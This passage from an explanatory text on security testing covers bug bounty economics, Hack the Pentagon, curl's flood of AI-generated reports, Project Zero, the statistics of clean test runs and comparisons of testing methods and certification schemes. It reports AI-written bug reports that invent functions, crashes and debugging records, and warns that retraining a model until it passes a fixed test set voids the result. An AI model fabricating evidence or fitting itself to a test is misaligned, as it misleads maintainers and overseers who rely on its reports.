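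Few hunters could have lived on the money. Most people who received a reward from either programme received only one.

### Why hunters move on

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied how the rate of discovery changes as a programme ages, using the dates and amounts of rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne up to February 2016. Most programmes had a burst of discoveries in the first few weeks and then a long decline. Across all 35, the rate fell roughly as 1/t<sup>0.4</sup>, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme that pays for ten flaws in its first week will pay for about four in its tenth week and two in its fifty-second. Among the exceptions, Twitter's rate stayed almost constant, and that of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.

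Discoveries could decline because the easy flaws run out or because hunters leave. To see what hunters stood to gain by staying, Maillart and colleagues multiplied how often hunters reached a k-th flaw by those hunters' total earnings at that point.

| | How often hunters reach a k-th flaw | Total earned by then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one programme | falls as k<sup>−1.85</sup> | rises as k<sup>1.40</sup> | falls as k<sup>−0.45</sup> |
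| Across all programmes | falls as k<sup>−1.05</sup> | rises as k<sup>1.24</sup> | rises as k<sup>0.19</sup> |

Within one programme, a hunter's expected payoff for the tenth flaw is about a third of that for the first. Across all programmes, the expected payoff for the tenth flaw is about one and a half times that for the first, so a hunter does better by moving between programmes than by continuing to search one.

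Bug hunters seemed to move to new programmes when they opened. Each new programme that opened in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to each existing one, in the simplest version of a regression on 1,212 monthly report counts. The effect was weaker for the oldest programmes, which the researchers had expected to lose the most. A lack of reports to an old programme is therefore hard to interpret, because the programme may be secure or may have lost its hunters to a newer one.

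Programmes with twice as many hunters found about 2.1 times as many flaws. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for a theory that each hunter has a particular mix of skills and soon finds all the flaws those skills can uncover. They advise programmes to recruit newcomers instead of trying harder to keep hunters who have done well. Causation may partly run the other way, since software with many flaws should attract more hunters.

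### Hack the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense ran the federal government's first bug bounty from 18 April to 12 May 2016, letting vetted hunters attack five of its public websites. According to Dark Reading's *'Hack The Pentagon' Paid 117 Hackers Who Found Bugs In DoD Websites*, 1,410 people registered, 252 sent at least one report, and 117 earned rewards of between $100 and $15,000. The first report arrived after 13 minutes, and nearly 200 had arrived within six hours, according to HackerOne's *Hack the Pentagon*.

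The hunters sent 1,189 reports. According to the Department of Defense, 138 of them, about 12%, described valid and unique flaws. The Department repaired all 138 flaws. Many of the other reports were duplicates, according to Federal News Network. HackerOne sorted the reports, a task that the Department says normally takes hundreds of hours. The pilot cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hunters.

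U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* reports that the pilot achieved one of its aims, which was to find flaws more cheaply than other methods do. This is plausible, but the figures don't include a hired firm's test of the same five sites for comparison. The pilot also excluded the internal networks that a foreign spy would most want to enter.

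The free data-transfer program curl, founded by Daniel Stenberg, runs in phones, cars and televisions and has perhaps thirty billion installations. Its bug bounty paid hunters just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws between April 2019 and January 2026.

| Programme | Period | Paid to hunters | Flaws rewarded | Average per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 3 years | $580,000 | 501 | $1,160 |
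| Firefox | 3 years | $570,000 | 190 | $3,000 |
| Hack the Pentagon | 25 days | $75,000 | 138 | $540 |
| curl | Almost 7 years | Over $100,000 | 87 | About $1,150 |

These averages are well below the price of a professional penetration test, partly because hunters who find nothing are not paid. Of the people who registered for the Pentagon's bounty program, 1,158 sent no report, and the Department paid nothing for whatever time they spent looking.

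### What hunters leave alone

Like penetration testers, bounty hunters work within a scope that criminals can ignore. Even within that scope, they tend to avoid attacks that take a lot of time or money to develop, because they are paid only if the attack works and nobody else has reported it first. An attack on a security chip, for example, might take months and require a laboratory.

Vendors can respond by raising rewards. In spring 2026, SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reported that Google had increased its top reward to $1.5 million. To earn it, a hunter has to gain lasting control of the security chip in a Pixel phone without the owner touching anything.

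Even rewards of this size may not be enough, because other buyers want the same flaws. Maillart and colleagues worry about sales on the black market, and recommend making it quick and easy to sell a flaw to the vendor. Brokers also buy flaws openly and resell them to governments. In 2019 one broker, Zerodium, advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. The seller has to keep the flaw secret, because the broker's customers want to go on using it and the vendor would fix it.

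Bounties also do little about weaknesses in a product's overall design. Finifter and colleagues found far more critical flaws in Firefox than in Chrome, and thought the reason was a difference in architecture. Chrome ran the code that displays web pages in a separate process with few privileges, so an attacker who broke into that process still couldn't do much to the rest of the computer. Firefox then had no such barrier. A hunter could earn $3,000 for each of several memory errors in Firefox. Splitting the browser into separate processes would probably have improved security more than dozens of such reports, but a suggestion to do so doesn't identify a flaw that anyone can reproduce and patch.

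### Project Zero

Some companies pay their own staff to attack other companies' products. The best-known team is Project Zero, which Google set up in 2014. Its researchers look for serious flaws in widely used software and hardware, including competitors' products. They mostly attack copies on their own machines, so they don't need the vendor to invite them or define a scope. Because they draw a salary, they can spend months on one difficult target without worrying that someone else will report the same flaw first.

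Project Zero also sets its own terms for disclosure. It tells the vendor about a flaw privately and normally publishes the details if the vendor hasn't fixed it within 90 days. A bounty hunter has less power over a slow vendor, because she usually forfeits her reward if she publishes early.

Deadlines can put users at risk. In January 2015 the team published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, and Microsoft complained that its customers might suffer. The argument for a deadline is that attackers may already know about the flaw, and that a vendor with no deadline can leave its customers exposed indefinitely.

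The team has also found flaws in the basic design of processors. In 2017 one of its researchers, Jann Horn, worked out how to steal secrets from modern processors, which save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting that work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work, but it leaves traces that an attacker can measure. Other researchers independently found the same flaws, known as Meltdown and Spectre. The flaws affected chips from several manufacturers, and the repairs were so complicated that the details stayed private for about seven months, far beyond the usual deadline.

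Project Zero avoids two weaknesses of the other arrangements because the vendor neither pays the testers, as it does under the Common Criteria, nor chooses what they examine. But it is a small team, and few companies are rich enough to fund one or depend enough on other people's software to justify it.

### Invalid reports

Triage has always been a large part of the work of running a bug bounty. About seven in eight reports to the Pentagon's program earned nothing, years before chatbots could write them. AI greatly increased the work of triage in 2025, as curl's maintainers have described in detail.

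Until 2024, the maintainers confirmed a little over 15% of reports as vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%. In a talk from early 2026, Stenberg estimated that between 30% and 70% of submissions were "AI slop", although he found the exact rate hard to assess. His slides for another talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), examine one example. The report describes a flaw in a function that doesn't exist and a crash that never happened, and it includes an invented record of a debugging session.

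Someone who knows curl well still has to establish all this, even if the reporter may have spent only a minute on the report. The rewards made matters worse. They rose with severity from $500 to $10,000, and LWN, a news site about free software, quotes Stenberg as saying that this was why every report arrived labelled critical. He tried making reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He also tried banning offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little.

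curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. The slop then almost disappeared, as Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, reported in April, but the number of reports went up.

| | Reports, compared with 2024 | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | About 15% |
| 2025 | 2 to 2.5 times as many | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | 4 to 5 times as many | 15% to 16% |

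If these rough figures are right, the maintainers confirmed fewer flaws in 2025 than in 2024, although they received at least twice as many reports. By spring 2026, when they paid no bounties, they were confirming flaws at four or five times the 2024 rate.

The poor reports may have dropped off because the money was gone, or because AI models improved over the same months. Google's experience suggests that better models aren't the whole explanation. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its bounty for open-source software, which still paid rewards. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company's reason, a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Poor reports were therefore still overwhelming a paid programme months after they had practically stopped at an unpaid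 one.

HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and most had no real increase in reports during 2025, which is evidence against the money theory. Stenberg suspects that money is a large part of the explanation, but says he doesn't know exactly why curl suffered more than the others.

### When valid reports outpace repair

Vendors invented bounties because finding flaws was slow, skilled work that few people would do unpaid. AI now lets people do this work with little effort. According to Stenberg's slides, a maintainer still needs between a few hours and a few days to understand a report and decide whether it describes a vulnerability. Good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. Fixing the flaw is usually quick, but few reports include a fix.

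HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty on 27 March 2026 for this reason, saying that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted". The program's 80/20 split was based on the assumption that discovery most needed money. The pause also cut off funding for the bug bounty of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, according to the project's *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

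SecurityWeek reports that Google instead cut the basic reward for a memory error in Chrome to $500, with more for flaws that are easier to reach or exploit, and that some rewards fell by a factor of ten. Google also asked bug hunters to send a short report with a working demonstration, because AI has made long write-ups effortless. For Android, it shifted money towards the kinds of flaw that AI tools have more trouble finding. Google still expected its total payouts in 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

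curl had already given up rewards, so it had no prices to change. It accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July 2026, so that the maintainers could rest, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, announced. By October it was receiving about ten new reports a day for a time. Every one of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI, according to Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, and most were accurate, though far too long. People had urged him to ignore them on principle. He replied that this would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws.

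Many of the reports describe a real bug that isn't a vulnerability, and AI models are still poor at telling the difference. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, complains that models try bizarre combinations of curl's options, in sequences no real application is likely to use, until something unexpected happens. Human reporters also exaggerate, but maintainers now get exaggerated reports several times a day.

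In the same post, Stenberg announced that, from 26 October, reporters should post flaws of low or medium severity on a public website. Over 90% of submissions in the last few years had been below high severity. The maintainers hoped that outsiders would help assess the reports and check the fixes. The drawback is that attackers can read about a flaw before it is fixed, which he accepts as unfortunate but unavoidable.

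Whenever curl announces a set of flaws, outside researchers feed them to AI models and search for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code, or for gaps in the fix. This is the fourth step of Weissman's method, generalising from a confirmed flaw, and it now takes so little effort that they do it soon after each release.

However, AI may weaken one of the main advantages of a bounty. Maillart and colleagues argued that a crowd finds more flaws because its members think differently. If most of them use the same few models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Stenberg describes detailed duplicate reports from people using the same tools. Attackers can use those tools too, so a flaw that several hunters find in the same week is more likely to have also been found by criminals.

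Developers can also search for flaws without bounty hunters. After Anthropic reported a high-severity flaw in curl, the project joined the company's scanning programme for important open-source software. The first batch contained 45 findings. By Stenberg's weekly email of 14 November 2026, the maintainers had confirmed five of them as vulnerabilities. That share, about 11%, is close to the Pentagon's in 2016, but the curl maintainers judged almost all the other findings to be real bugs, though not vulnerabilities.

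Maintainers still have to deal with what the scanner finds. A second batch of 25 low-severity findings arrived in early December. Stenberg explained in an email on 5 December that the maintainers had set the batch aside until after their next release, because they already had 19 vulnerabilities to document for it.

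## What follows when testers find nothing

When a test finds no failure, the owner has to decide what to conclude from that. James P. Anderson wrote in 1972 that if a tiger team fails to break in, the system's security is unknown. In principle, though, the owner can learn something from the result. If 50 of 100 websites have a serious flaw, and a team finds such a flaw 80% of the time, it will find nothing on the 50 sound sites and 10 of the flawed ones. An owner whose site is among those 60 can therefore lower her estimate of the chance of a flaw from 50% to 10 in 60, or about 17%. If the team found only 20% of such flaws, it would miss 40 of them, and the chance would fall only to 44%.

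Nobody knows whether the figure for a particular team is 80% or 20%. A fixed protocol avoids this problem for accidental failures, because the number of trials without a failure puts an upper bound on the failure rate.

### No failures in a thousand trials

Suppose a developer picks 1,000 requests at random from those users send to its AI model, and the model handles all of them safely. The true failure rate could still be 0.1%, because a model with that rate would get through 1,000 requests without a failure 37% of the time. A model with a 1% failure rate would do so less than once in 20,000 tries.

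Statisticians usually rule out failure rates that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, where p is the failure rate. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

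Surgeons often read that a new operation has had no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that they apply the rule of three to such reports when the sample is larger than 30. If none of 50 patients had complications, the true complication rate could still be as high as 6%.

If people use the model ten million times, a clean test that puts the failure rate at no more than 0.3% is still compatible with up to about 30,000 failures. The developer would need 30 million clean trials to reduce that figure to one.

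The limit applies to the underlying failure rate. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that people have misread it as meaning that a future run will have at most three failures. If the true rate were 0.3%, further runs of 1,000 requests would average three failures, but about a third of them would have four or more. Over ten million uses, chance would matter much less, and the total number of failures would probably be within a few hundred of 30,000.

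The 3/n limit is also not a best guess of the failure rate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue that cautious upper limits can backfire when used to make decisions, and that people should instead be candid and use everything they know. For example, if very similar models have failed once in 100,000 requests, the developer should probably expect about 100 failures in ten million uses. Planning for the upper limit of 30,000 would exaggerate the problem by a factor of 300. However, the developer would then have to defend the claim that the models are similar, which the 3/n limit doesn't require.

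### When someone chooses the inputs

The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the system will meet in use, which is false when an attacker chooses the inputs. In Karger and Schell's study of Multics, 69,000 attempts produced no dangerous component failure, so the chance of one was below about 1 in 23,000 per attempt, if the attempts were independent. But they also found a design error that would have let a spy who knew of it get past the processor's permission check at will. Ross Anderson makes the general point in *Assurance and Sustainability* that a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident gives little assurance if an opponent can engineer the inputs that cause it.

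FFmpeg, a free program that many online services use to process video, is a recent example. Researchers have tested it for years by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg that every fuzzer and human reviewer missed for 16 years, until an AI model found it.

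FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mark a position that belongs to no slice. Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame. If someone builds a frame with 65,536, one slice gets the reserved number, and the program treats an empty position as part of the picture and writes outside its memory. A random file would almost never contain such a frame, so the failure rate in random testing was practically zero. An attacker could cause the failure every time with one file, although Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to do much more than crash the program with it.

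An attacker who knows no such trick can still keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1%, the chance that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. After 3,000 attempts, that chance is 95%. The developer who saw no failures in 1,000 trials could easily have a model with this failure rate.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating a failed attack achieves nothing. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.

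Limiting the number of attempts can be more useful than lowering the failure rate. A tester who tried 1,000 random codes on the shop's password-reset page would almost certainly have found nothing, but an attacker could try all one million. If the page had locked after five guesses, an attacker would have had a five-in-a-million chance of guessing the same code.

### Why long testing leaves flaws behind

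Testers usually repair the flaws they find, so an owner might hope that enough testing would remove them all. Testing does work well against a single flaw. If a share E of all possible inputs triggers the flaw, the chance that it stays hidden after t random tests is about e<sup>−Et</sup>, which shrinks quickly as t grows.

The failure rate of a large system falls far more slowly, only as k/t, where t is the testing time and k is a constant that depends on the system and on how widely the testers look. The mean time between failures is therefore about t/k, which grows in proportion to t. According to Ross Anderson, researchers first saw this pattern in the records of IBM's mainframe operating systems. Engineers who build safety-critical systems have a rule that a million hours between failures requires at least a million hours of testing. This rule was one of the main arguments against President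 Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence, which nobody could have tested fully before using it.

Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, explain how a large number of flaws, each following e<sup>−Et</sup>, can together give an expected failure rate of k/t. The expected failure rate after t tests is the sum of E × e<sup>−Et</sup> over all the flaws. By then, testing has probably removed any flaw that many inputs trigger, and a flaw that very few inputs trigger hardly ever causes a failure, so most of the remaining failures come from flaws with an E of about 1/t.

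Suppose a program begins with six flaws. One input in ten triggers the most obvious flaw, one in a hundred triggers the next, and so on down to one in a million.

| Random tests so far | Chance that a lone flaw triggered by 1 input in 1,000 is still hidden | Expected failure rate of the program with six flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1 in 210 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 in 2,100 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 1 in 21,000 |

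Ten times as much testing makes the program only ten times as reliable. After 10,000 tests, there is about a 95% chance that another 1,000 would all pass, even though at least two of the six flaws probably remain.

Even this modest improvement applies only to the kind of test the testers ran. Brady and colleagues show that the failure rate testers measure is almost no help in predicting how the program will behave for a customer who uses it differently. In their experience of software development, a debugging team finds bugs quickly at first and then fewer and fewer, but the next tester often finds important bugs quickly. Schell saw the same pattern with penetration teams. Brady and colleagues recommend having different testers work at the same time instead of one after another.

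### An attacker with ten flaws

Ross Anderson uses the same mathematics to compare attackers with defenders. He imagines a product like Windows with a million flaws, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. A small team of attackers can do 10,000 hours of testing a year. The defenders work for a large intelligence agency with the source code and many experts, and can do the equivalent of 100 million.

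After a year the attackers have found about 10 flaws and the defenders about 100,000, a tenth of all the flaws. The chance that the defenders have found any particular flaw the attackers know is therefore 10%. If the flaws are independent, the chance that they have found all ten is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. Anderson adds that by then the vendor would be so swamped with the defenders' reports that it would have found an excuse to stop fixing the flaws.

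The defenders would need to find about 93% of the million flaws to have even a 50% chance of finding all ten. At the same pace, that would take them 27 years. A penetration tester who spent two working weeks on this product would find nothing 92% of the time.

The 10% figure is not far from what researchers have found. According to a press release quoted by Flashpoint, RAND estimated that a second person had about a 5.7% chance per year of finding the same secret flaw. Such flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average.

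The weakest part of the example is its assumption that flaws are independent. In *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Ozment criticises most such models for assuming this. Anderson accepts that real flaws are correlated. If 90% of a product's flaws are of one type, such as buffer overflows, and the vendor adopts a tool that traps all of them, those flaws perhaps count as only one in the model. If the attackers' ten flaws were all of that type, a single repair would fix all ten. In practice, he notes, vendors have spent years on this type of flaw without quite getting rid of it.

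As evidence of correlation, Anderson cites a study of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. In that study, *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter traced 140 vulnerabilities reported between 1998 and 2005 to the versions that introduced them, and found that 87 had been there from the start of the study. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a difference too large to be chance. Earlier, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate.

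The study is better evidence that flaws run out than that they are correlated. Ozment and Schechter saw people report several related flaws at once after discovering a new type of mistake or a badly written piece of code, but they merged such reports into one before counting so that the data points would be independent. They also had no measure of how hard people were looking, so some of the decline could be due to people losing interest, as bounty hunters do.

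People found the old flaws slowly. Half of those reported took more than two and a half years to find. After seven and a half years, people had found an estimated 67.6% of the total, according to the only one of seven statistical models that fitted the data. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005), an earlier analysis, had predicted faster progress from a smaller set of data. If Anderson's defenders had found 67.6% of the flaws, the chance that these included all ten of the attackers' would still be only 2%.

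Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020 and 263 vulnerabilities in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Known flaws per line of code kept falling with almost every release, though newly written code wasn't clearly safer than before. The latest releases may look better than they are, because people haven't had time to find their flaws.

Carlini and colleagues ran an AI model on OpenBSD's code about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. Besides several dozen other findings, the model found a flaw in code from 1998 that let anyone on the internet crash an OpenBSD machine that accepted connections. People had been reading that code for 27 years without reporting the flaw.

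Firefox's developers drew a more hopeful conclusion after one search by the same model led them to fix 271 vulnerabilities. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the flaws in a program like Firefox are finite, the model can find every kind that a human expert can, and defenders will soon be able to find them all. In Anderson's terms, AI could give defenders enough hours of testing to find nearly all of the million flaws instead of a tenth.

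This is possible, but only if defenders search more thoroughly than attackers with the same tools and fix flaws faster than they introduce new ones. If flaws were running out, reports of them should eventually become rarer. In September 2026, reports of flaws in Linux, the free operating system that runs most servers, were still rising steeply, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026).

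### Estimating what two teams missed

An owner who hires two teams can estimate how many flaws both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another, working separately, finds 15, with 5 flaws on both lists. The second team found 5 of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws in the system, its 15 flaws are a quarter of the total, so the system has about 60. Together the teams have found 30 different flaws (20 + 15 − 5), so about 30 remain undiscovered.

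The estimate is rough because it depends on the small number of flaws the teams found in common. If that number had been three instead of five, the estimated total would have been 100.

The estimate also tends to be too low, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the system has 15 easy flaws and 200 hard ones. The first team finds 10 easy and 10 hard flaws, and the second finds 7 easy and 8 hard. On average, they will have between four and five easy flaws in common and almost no hard ones, or about five in all. The owner sees the same numbers as before and again estimates 60 flaws, but the system has 215.

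Teams with similar training or tools will overlap in what they find for the same reason, as bounty hunters who use the same AI models already do. Linux kernel developers tell people to treat any bug they find with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Many duplicates show only that few flaws those tools can find are left, but an owner might conclude that few flaws are left at all.

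The formula can also overestimate the total. If one team attacks the website and the other attacks the office network, they may find no flaws in common, and the formula then gives an infinite total. If neither team finds any flaws, it gives no answer.

### What to report with a clean result

Owners can also count each team as one trial. The 3/n approximation is poor for very small samples, but the exact formula still works. The 95% upper limit on the share of similar teams that would succeed is 95% after one team has tried and failed, and 26% after ten independent teams have. James Anderson's claim that a failed attack leaves security unknown is therefore nearly right when a single team has failed and the owner knows nothing else about it.

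Ross Anderson thinks the most important things to ask about a product are how much effort capable people put into testing it and whether they tell you everything they found. The details depend on the kind of test:

| Result | What the owner may conclude | What the testers must report |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in n random trials | The failure rate in similar use is probably below 3/n | The number of trials, where the inputs came from and what counted as a failure |
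| A passed conformance test | The product met the listed requirements in the cases tested | The requirements, the cases and the parts of the product left out |
| One team searched and found nothing | A serious flaw is less likely than before, by an amount that depends on the team's ability | Hours, skills, access, scope and the attacks that failed |
| A second team found flaws, but no new ones | Few flaws remain of the kinds that both teams can find | Both lists, and any tools or information the teams shared |
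| A bounty received no valid reports | Very little, unless many people were looking | The reward, and how many people tried and for how long |

Every entry also needs the version and settings of the system, because a repair or an update can introduce new flaws.

Testers should also report the failures that came before a clean result. Suppose the AI developer's first run had three failures in 1,000 requests, and the developer retrained the model until it handled all 1,000 safely. The 3/n limit no longer holds, because the developer has fitted the model to those requests and needs to test it on 1,000 new ones. The limit also doesn't hold if a vendor tests several versions of its product and publishes only the clean run.

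A report of a search should also give its date and describe the tools used. Before the search that led to 271 repairs, Firefox's developers had used an earlier AI model from the same company, which led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. Mozilla reports that the 271 repairs came two releases later. A reader told only that the first search was finished, and not which model had done it, could not have guessed how much it had missed.

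## Experiments and security schemes that use both methods

A software owner can't tell from the description of one search, however careful, what a different method would have found. Someone has to run several methods on the same software and compare the results, as researchers at North Carolina State University have done with electronic health record systems, which clinics use to keep patients' notes.

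A 2009 law set aside up to $34 billion for the use of certified health record systems in the United States. Smith, Austin and colleagues (2010) warned in *Challenges for Protecting the Privacy of Health Information* that the required certification could leave common vulnerabilities undetected.

### Four methods on the same software

Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, tried four methods on three record systems. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a free system with almost four million lines of code that clinics use in Haiti, Sierra Leone and elsewhere. They used these methods:

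- Planned manual tests follow written steps and have an expected result. The team ran 131 of them, based on a public list of requirements for web applications. In one, an administrator tries to create an account with the password "Passw0rd", which the software should reject as too common.
- In exploratory manual tests, people look for flaws wherever their knowledge takes them. Sixty-three graduate students spent three hours each on this.
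- Automated attack tools take a recording of normal use and send the software many altered versions of it. A tool might replace the number that identifies a hospital ward with a short program, to see whether the software runs it.
- Static analysis tools never run the software. They search its code for suspicious patterns, such as a database connection that might stay open after an error.

Compliance testing is a form of conformance testing, and penetration testing is a form of adversarial search. Tools for both methods apply fixed rules, although an attack tool can generate thousands of inputs from its rules.

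| Method | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Flaws no other method found | Flaws per hour, for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned manual tests | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory manual tests | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Automated attack tools | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static analysis tools | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

Together, the methods found 1,033 different flaws, but only 30 of them, about 3%, were found by more than one method. Static analysis had one flaw in common with the other methods, an error page that revealed too much about the system. If the owner treated static analysis and the students as two teams and used the fish-counting formula, she would estimate that OpenMRS had about 152,000 flaws. The formula fails here because the tools and the students checked for different kinds of flaws.

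The students found five times as many flaws as the planned tests did, but the flaws they found were less varied. Of the students' 185 findings, 119 were injection flaws, in which the software treats text typed by an attacker as a command or a program. Someone who has found one such flaw can quickly try the same trick in every input box on every page.

The planned tests found at least one flaw in nine of the ten categories on a widely used list of the worst web application risks, while each of the other methods found flaws in seven. None of the methods was meant to find flaws in the tenth category, outdated components. The planned tests did best on logins and identity, where they found 13 of the 17 known flaws. Testers who follow a written list of tests have to check the dull parts of a system, and the planned tests found 11 flaws that all 63 students had missed.

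### Why the two studies disagree

According to the figures that Elder and colleagues reproduce, the planned tests in the earlier study found 136 flaws across the three systems, compared with 13 for the exploratory tests.

Much of this difference comes from which requirements were tested. In the earlier study, 58 of the 137 planned tests concerned logs, the records a system keeps of who did what, and 99 of the 136 flaws were logging failures. The OpenMRS team ran only five logging tests and found three logging flaws. The number of flaws a conformance test finds depends heavily on which requirements its writers cared about.

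The exploratory testers also had less time in the earlier study. Six people spent a total of 30 hours on one system, and the other two systems each had one tester, who spent about 15 hours. One of those two testers found no flaws in a system where the planned tests found 36.

The speeds are even harder to compare. In the earlier study, an automated attack tool found 71 flaws an hour in one system, while the students testing OpenMRS found about one every two hours. Elder and colleagues suspect that the earlier team counted every correct alert as a flaw. On OpenMRS, 787 correct alerts corresponded to 23 flaws. One of the two tools also raised 2,597 false alarms that someone had to review. Austin and colleagues counted the time spent reviewing possible flaws but not the time spent setting up.

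Even the later study's hourly rates depend on who did the work and how the flaws were counted. The students explored OpenMRS at the end of their course, when they already knew the software well. Their rate of 2.22 flaws an hour also counts a flaw again each time another student finds it. They found 185 different flaws in 189 hours, or about one an hour. Using static analysis, the students also found about one flaw an hour, while the researchers, who had more practice with it, found between 18 and 32.

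Counting flaws by severity is no easier. Static analysis tools labelled as serious flaws 233 functions that didn't sufficiently restrict incoming requests, while an attack tool reported the lack of protection against forged requests as one minor flaw. Elder and colleagues moved all 233 into the less severe group.

Both studies found that the two methods rarely detect the same flaws, though the studies used different software, testers and rules for counting. This finding is much better supported than any ranking of the methods.

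### More tools and more testers

*Comparing Effectiveness and Efficiency of Interactive Application Security Testing (IAST)* (Seth, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2023) added a fifth method to the OpenMRS comparison. This method uses a tool that runs inside the software and inspects the code that each request passes through. It found 52 flaws, at 2.14 an hour, that the first four methods had missed despite producing more than a thousand findings.

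Different people using the same method also find different flaws. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, asked ten professionals to spend at least ten hours each attacking a university network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals found 49 different flaws in all, but nobody found more than 13, and most of the flaws were each found by only one or two people.

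All ten found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system, so any one of them could have shown an owner that a break-in was possible. But a repair list based on one tester's findings would have covered, at best, about a quarter of the flaws the group found. Lin and colleagues also tested AI agents, and the best one, built on models from 2025, found nine valid flaws and came second overall.

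*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells static analysis, suggests that AI models haven't removed the case for fixed rules. The models usually found familiar, obviously dangerous flaws in JavaScript code, such as a password written into a program. They were worse at systematically spotting every missing limit or repeated mistake, and they could mistake harmless code for a flaw because it looked like one. The results show that the models and the company's tool find different things, but they can't show which is better, because the benchmark counts only flaws that the tool reported and so automatically gives it a score of 100%.

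### Four ways to require both

Few owners can afford five methods and ten testers. Several certification schemes and regulators instead require some adversarial search alongside fixed rules.

| Scheme | Who chooses and pays the testers | What is fixed | What is left open | What happens to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPN, for products in France | The sponsor, usually the vendor, from a list of approved laboratories | The working time, the product version and a set of conformance tests | Which attacks to try, and in what order | A government agency reviews them before the sponsor sees them |
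| PCI DSS, for businesses that handle card data | The business | How often to test, and the minimum coverage | The attacks | The business repairs exploitable flaws and shows the report to its assessor |
| CBEST, TIBER-EU and DORA, for financial firms | The firm, under an authority's supervision | The stages of the test and which services it covers | The route in | The firm gives the authority a repair plan |
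| The smartcard attack list | The vendor | The attacks that every laboratory must consider | How to carry them out, and what else to try | A working group can add new attacks to the list |

### A fixed budget for attacks

France introduced its first-level security certification, CSPN, as a trial in 2008. The French national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, sets out the rules in *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau des produits des technologies de l'information* (2023). A laboratory normally gets 25 person-days within eight weeks to evaluate a product, plus ten more if the product relies on cryptography. The agency can approve a different budget of between 15 and 60 days.

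Twenty-five days is about 200 hours, somewhat less than the 257 that Karger and Schell spent on Multics. Insurers have long bought security tests with a fixed limit on effort. According to *Assurance and Sustainability*, their laboratories look for flaws in a lock or an alarm until the allotted effort is spent, then approve it, reject it or demand changes. Ross Anderson and his colleagues had two person-weeks to test a cheap burglar alarm. The time allowed can also be far too short. Anderson says that the US Food and Drug Administration allows about half a day for each medical device, and that its engineers see only the paperwork.

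A CSPN evaluation has a fixed part and an open part. For the fixed part, ANSSI's *Critères pour l'évaluation en vue d'une certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2024) requires the laboratory to write and carry out a test plan for every security function the vendor claims. These tests check the claims and show the testers how the product works before they attack it.

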